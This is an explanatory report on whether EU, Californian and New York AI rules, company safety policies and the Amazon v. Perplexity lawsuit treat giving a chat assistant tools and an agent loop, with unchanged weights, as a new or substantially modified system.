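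The European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure of capability, but chose it partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It allows a 30% margin of error in those estimates. The underlying test, a significant change in capabilities, is broader, so a lawyer might argue that new tools meet it. But the rule applies to changes in the model, and a harness changes what the system can do without changing the model.

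### When the system changes and the model doesn't

The Act's rules for systems take more account of the harness. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, such as those companies use to choose job applicants. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI safety components in certain products.

A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of new functions that let a system use external tools and work more autonomously. A new harness can therefore require a new assessment even if the weights stay the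 same.

Adding tools to a system may not count as a substantial modification if the provider's first assessment already covered their later addition. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the original system.

Most chat assistants have no such assessment to compare with, because their providers didn't sell them as high-risk systems. For these, the test is whether somebody has changed the intended purpose. A company that uses a general chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't changed the model.

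Agents make this rule harder to apply. Schnurr considers a chat system whose provider adds tools and planning. A customer connects it to their company's other software, and while carrying out a broader task, the agent does something that would count as high-risk in a purpose-built system, although nobody decided to use it for that purpose. Schnurr concludes that the rule is poorly suited to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour.

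Schnurr also recommends that routine updates not normally require a new assessment. This would benefit companies like Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave support or input to the research series. As a safeguard, Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. An assistant sold for "any office task" might therefore be high-risk before it has any tools, in which case turning it into an agent would not change its classification.

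Companies have another reason to leave older systems unchanged. According to Mondaq, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. A company that adds an agent loop to an old hiring assistant in 2028 could therefore lose the assistant's exemption.

### Guidance on agents in 2026

ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that the European Commission had updated its official answers to cover agents by May 2026. (The "brokers" in the title are agents, and RIA is the Spanish abbreviation for the AI Act.) The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as posing a systemic risk. This matters mainly for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, since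 the Act already presumes that models above that threshold pose a systemic risk. The Commission describes its views on agents as preliminary.

Other duties apply to both chat assistants and agents. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots and other interactive systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company with a customer-service chatbot already has this duty, so giving the chatbot the power to issue refunds doesn't trigger it.

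*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) examines agents whose behaviour drifts without anybody installing an update. The drift may go beyond what the provider anticipated and become a substantial modification. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace this drift. It advises providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The bookkeeper's invoice agent would have a very short list of external actions, but permission to send email would lengthen it.

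Few governments have written rules specifically for agents. Raji and Bashir found only one formal framework, Singapore's.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations is not covered, but modifying it with another 2 × 10²⁴, about 2% more, would bring it under the law. An addition of that size is far below the threshold in the EU's one-third rule.

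SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification qualifies. Since the phrase describes a model, a developer could reasonably argue that a new harness doesn't count.

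Another Californian law does cover changes to the system. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, it requires developers to publish documentation about the training data for a generative AI system or service, and to do so again after a "substantial modification". That other law defines the term as an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it works. Adding an agent loop would probably qualify, but the developer would then have to document the training data, which the loop doesn't change.

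California's lawmakers had also considered a broader rule for models. In SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a "post-training modification" could include giving a model tools or combining it with other software, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This wording would have covered turning an assistant into an agent without changing its weights.

Coverage under New York's RAISE Act also depends mainly on training. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and to certain models trained on a larger model's outputs if that training cost more than $5 million. Giving a model tools did not affect either test, though large developers had to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in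 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

### The companies' own thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly covers agentic systems that substantially extend the frontier of capability, even if OpenAI uses them only internally. It also applies when significant new features make an existing model's safety reports out of date, which could happen without further training.

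OpenAI applied the framework to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and used the safeguards for "High" biological and chemical capability as a precaution. The model and the tools were both new, so the launch doesn't show whether OpenAI would have done the same if only the tools had been new.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full new assessment in two cases. One was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also reflects improvements in training methods. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model. Anthropic used calendar time in the second case because it had no more precise way to measure such gains. A better harness could therefore lead to a new assessment eventually, but not immediately.

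Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around risk reports, which it promised to publish every three to six months. It also promised that when it released a significantly more capable model, it would explain how that model changed the latest report's conclusions. The policy now relies more on regular reviews of the company's models as a group and less on deciding whether each update is a new model.

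The policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. METR had published its assessment of the company's acceleration five days earlier.

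This threshold depends on a forecast and on how a company uses its models, so Anthropic could cross it without releasing a new model or altering an old one. The threshold can trigger precautions before the expected speed-up arrives. But outsiders will struggle to check a forecast that depends on unreleased models, as they do with METR's redacted evidence.

Companies that buy AI systems can set their own rules. At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues require reviewers to consider the model, the harness and the surrounding organisation when deciding how much autonomy to allow. Reviewers could therefore reach a different decision about the same model after its tools change.

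### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. The companies dispute whether the agent is part of the customer's browser or a separate visitor that needs Amazon's permission.

Amazon argued that an agent must identify itself and that a shop may refuse to deal with it. Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants, and accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. The company also said that the agent put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse for them.

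Perplexity replied that the agent acts only for the customer and has the same permissions as the customer. It argued that if people may shop through a browser, they may also choose software that clicks for them. It accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing customers ads.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon could probably show that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Later that month, an appeals court temporarily suspended her order, which allowed Comet to continue. Neither decision settled whether Perplexity had broken the law.

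Both arguments have awkward consequences. If the agent is the customer's tool, a shop may be unable to tell one customer from a company that runs thousands of agents. If every agent needs the shop's permission, large shops could block agents that compare their prices with those of rivals. Judge Chesney's reasoning makes the agent's access to the account decisive, so the same model would raise the issue if it logged in to buy a kettle but not if it only recommended one as a chat assistant.

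### Which rules does a new harness trigger?

The table applies these rules to a chat assistant that becomes an agent with its weights unchanged. Some of the answers are judgments.

| Rule | What it depends on | Does the new harness trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | Compute used to modify a model | No |
| EU duties for systemic risk | The model's risks throughout its life | The duty already applies, and should cover use as an agent |
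| EU substantial modification | A high-risk system's compliance and purpose | Often, unless the first assessment foresaw the change |
| SB 53 | Training compute and "substantially modified" models | Probably not, but developers set their own criteria |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Training compute and cost | No, but the yearly review may cover the change |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Capability and conditions of release | Yes, if the change is significant |
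| Anthropic's policy, May 2025 | Effective compute and elapsed time | Eventually |
| Amazon's argument | Who is using the account | Yes, when the agent logs in |

Training compute is the easiest of these to measure, but adding a harness doesn't change it. The rules that can cover a new harness mostly rely on the developer to decide whether a change is significant or whether it was foreseen in an earlier assessment. Developers know their systems best, but a new assessment could delay their product.

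*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends listing a system's external actions. Such a list could make it easier to check whether an updated system should be treated as new. An inspector doesn't need to measure a system's intelligence to establish whether it can send email or change a ledger. A rule could then require a new assessment when a provider adds an important action to the list.

Such a rule would still need a threshold, because users connect apps and turn off approvals every day, and a full assessment each time would be unworkable. The provider could instead assess the widest permissions its product allows, including combinations that few customers choose. A customer could then turn an assistant into an agent within those limits without a new assessment, but the provider would need one before extending the limits.
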